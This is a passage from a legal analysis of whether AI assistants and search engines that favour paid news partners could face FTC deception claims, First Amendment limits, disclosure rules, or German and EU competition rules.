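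An explicit promise would make it easier for the FTC to prove deception, because the agency presumes that express claims are material. OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT search "won't preference" partners, so proof that it boosted them would expose the company to a charge of making a false claim. A rival that had said nothing about partners would be safer, which gives companies a reason to avoid clear commitments.

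Search companies have also claimed protection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's page rankings as opinions and dismissed a claim by a company whose ranking had dropped. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), a federal court in New York compared a search engine's choice of results to a newspaper editor's choice of articles and dismissed a suit by activists whose pro-democracy writing Baidu had excluded. A law that required assistants to rank the Courier and the Herald without regard to their contracts would face the same defence.

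The Supreme Court strengthened that defence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. The Court left open whether this also applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. An assistant's developer could argue that choosing trustworthy sources is an editorial judgement. OpenAI's claim to be "not a newsroom" is in tension with that argument, although the First Amendment protects more than newsrooms.

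A disclosure requirement is easier to defend than a ban. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, and under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the government may require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. A short notice that the developer pays the Courier would be factual. The developer could argue that an answer about pensions isn't an advertisement, so the lenient test for advertising doesn't apply. A court would have to decide whether the requirement regulates a commercial relationship or the content of the answer.

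### When a feed does the work

These rules are harder to apply if the deal gets the Courier's articles to the assistant sooner instead of giving them a ranking bonus. For example, the ranking might favor recent articles and contracts might have no effect on it, but the assistant could still cite only the Courier all afternoon because the paper's articles arrive first through its partner feed.

In Britain, Google could reply that it had applied the same test to every article it held. The fair ranking requirement doesn't give the Herald a right to a feed. In the US, nobody has made a false claim, and users who want recent news are getting it.

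German law may go further, because section 94 also covers criteria that indirectly hinder certain services. The Herald could argue that a preference for recent articles systematically disadvantages papers to which the developer refuses a feed. The DMA may offer another route, because Article 6(12) requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access to their designated search engines. A feed that Google offers only to chosen partners might breach that duty. Google could answer that the Herald already has access through its crawler, like every other website.
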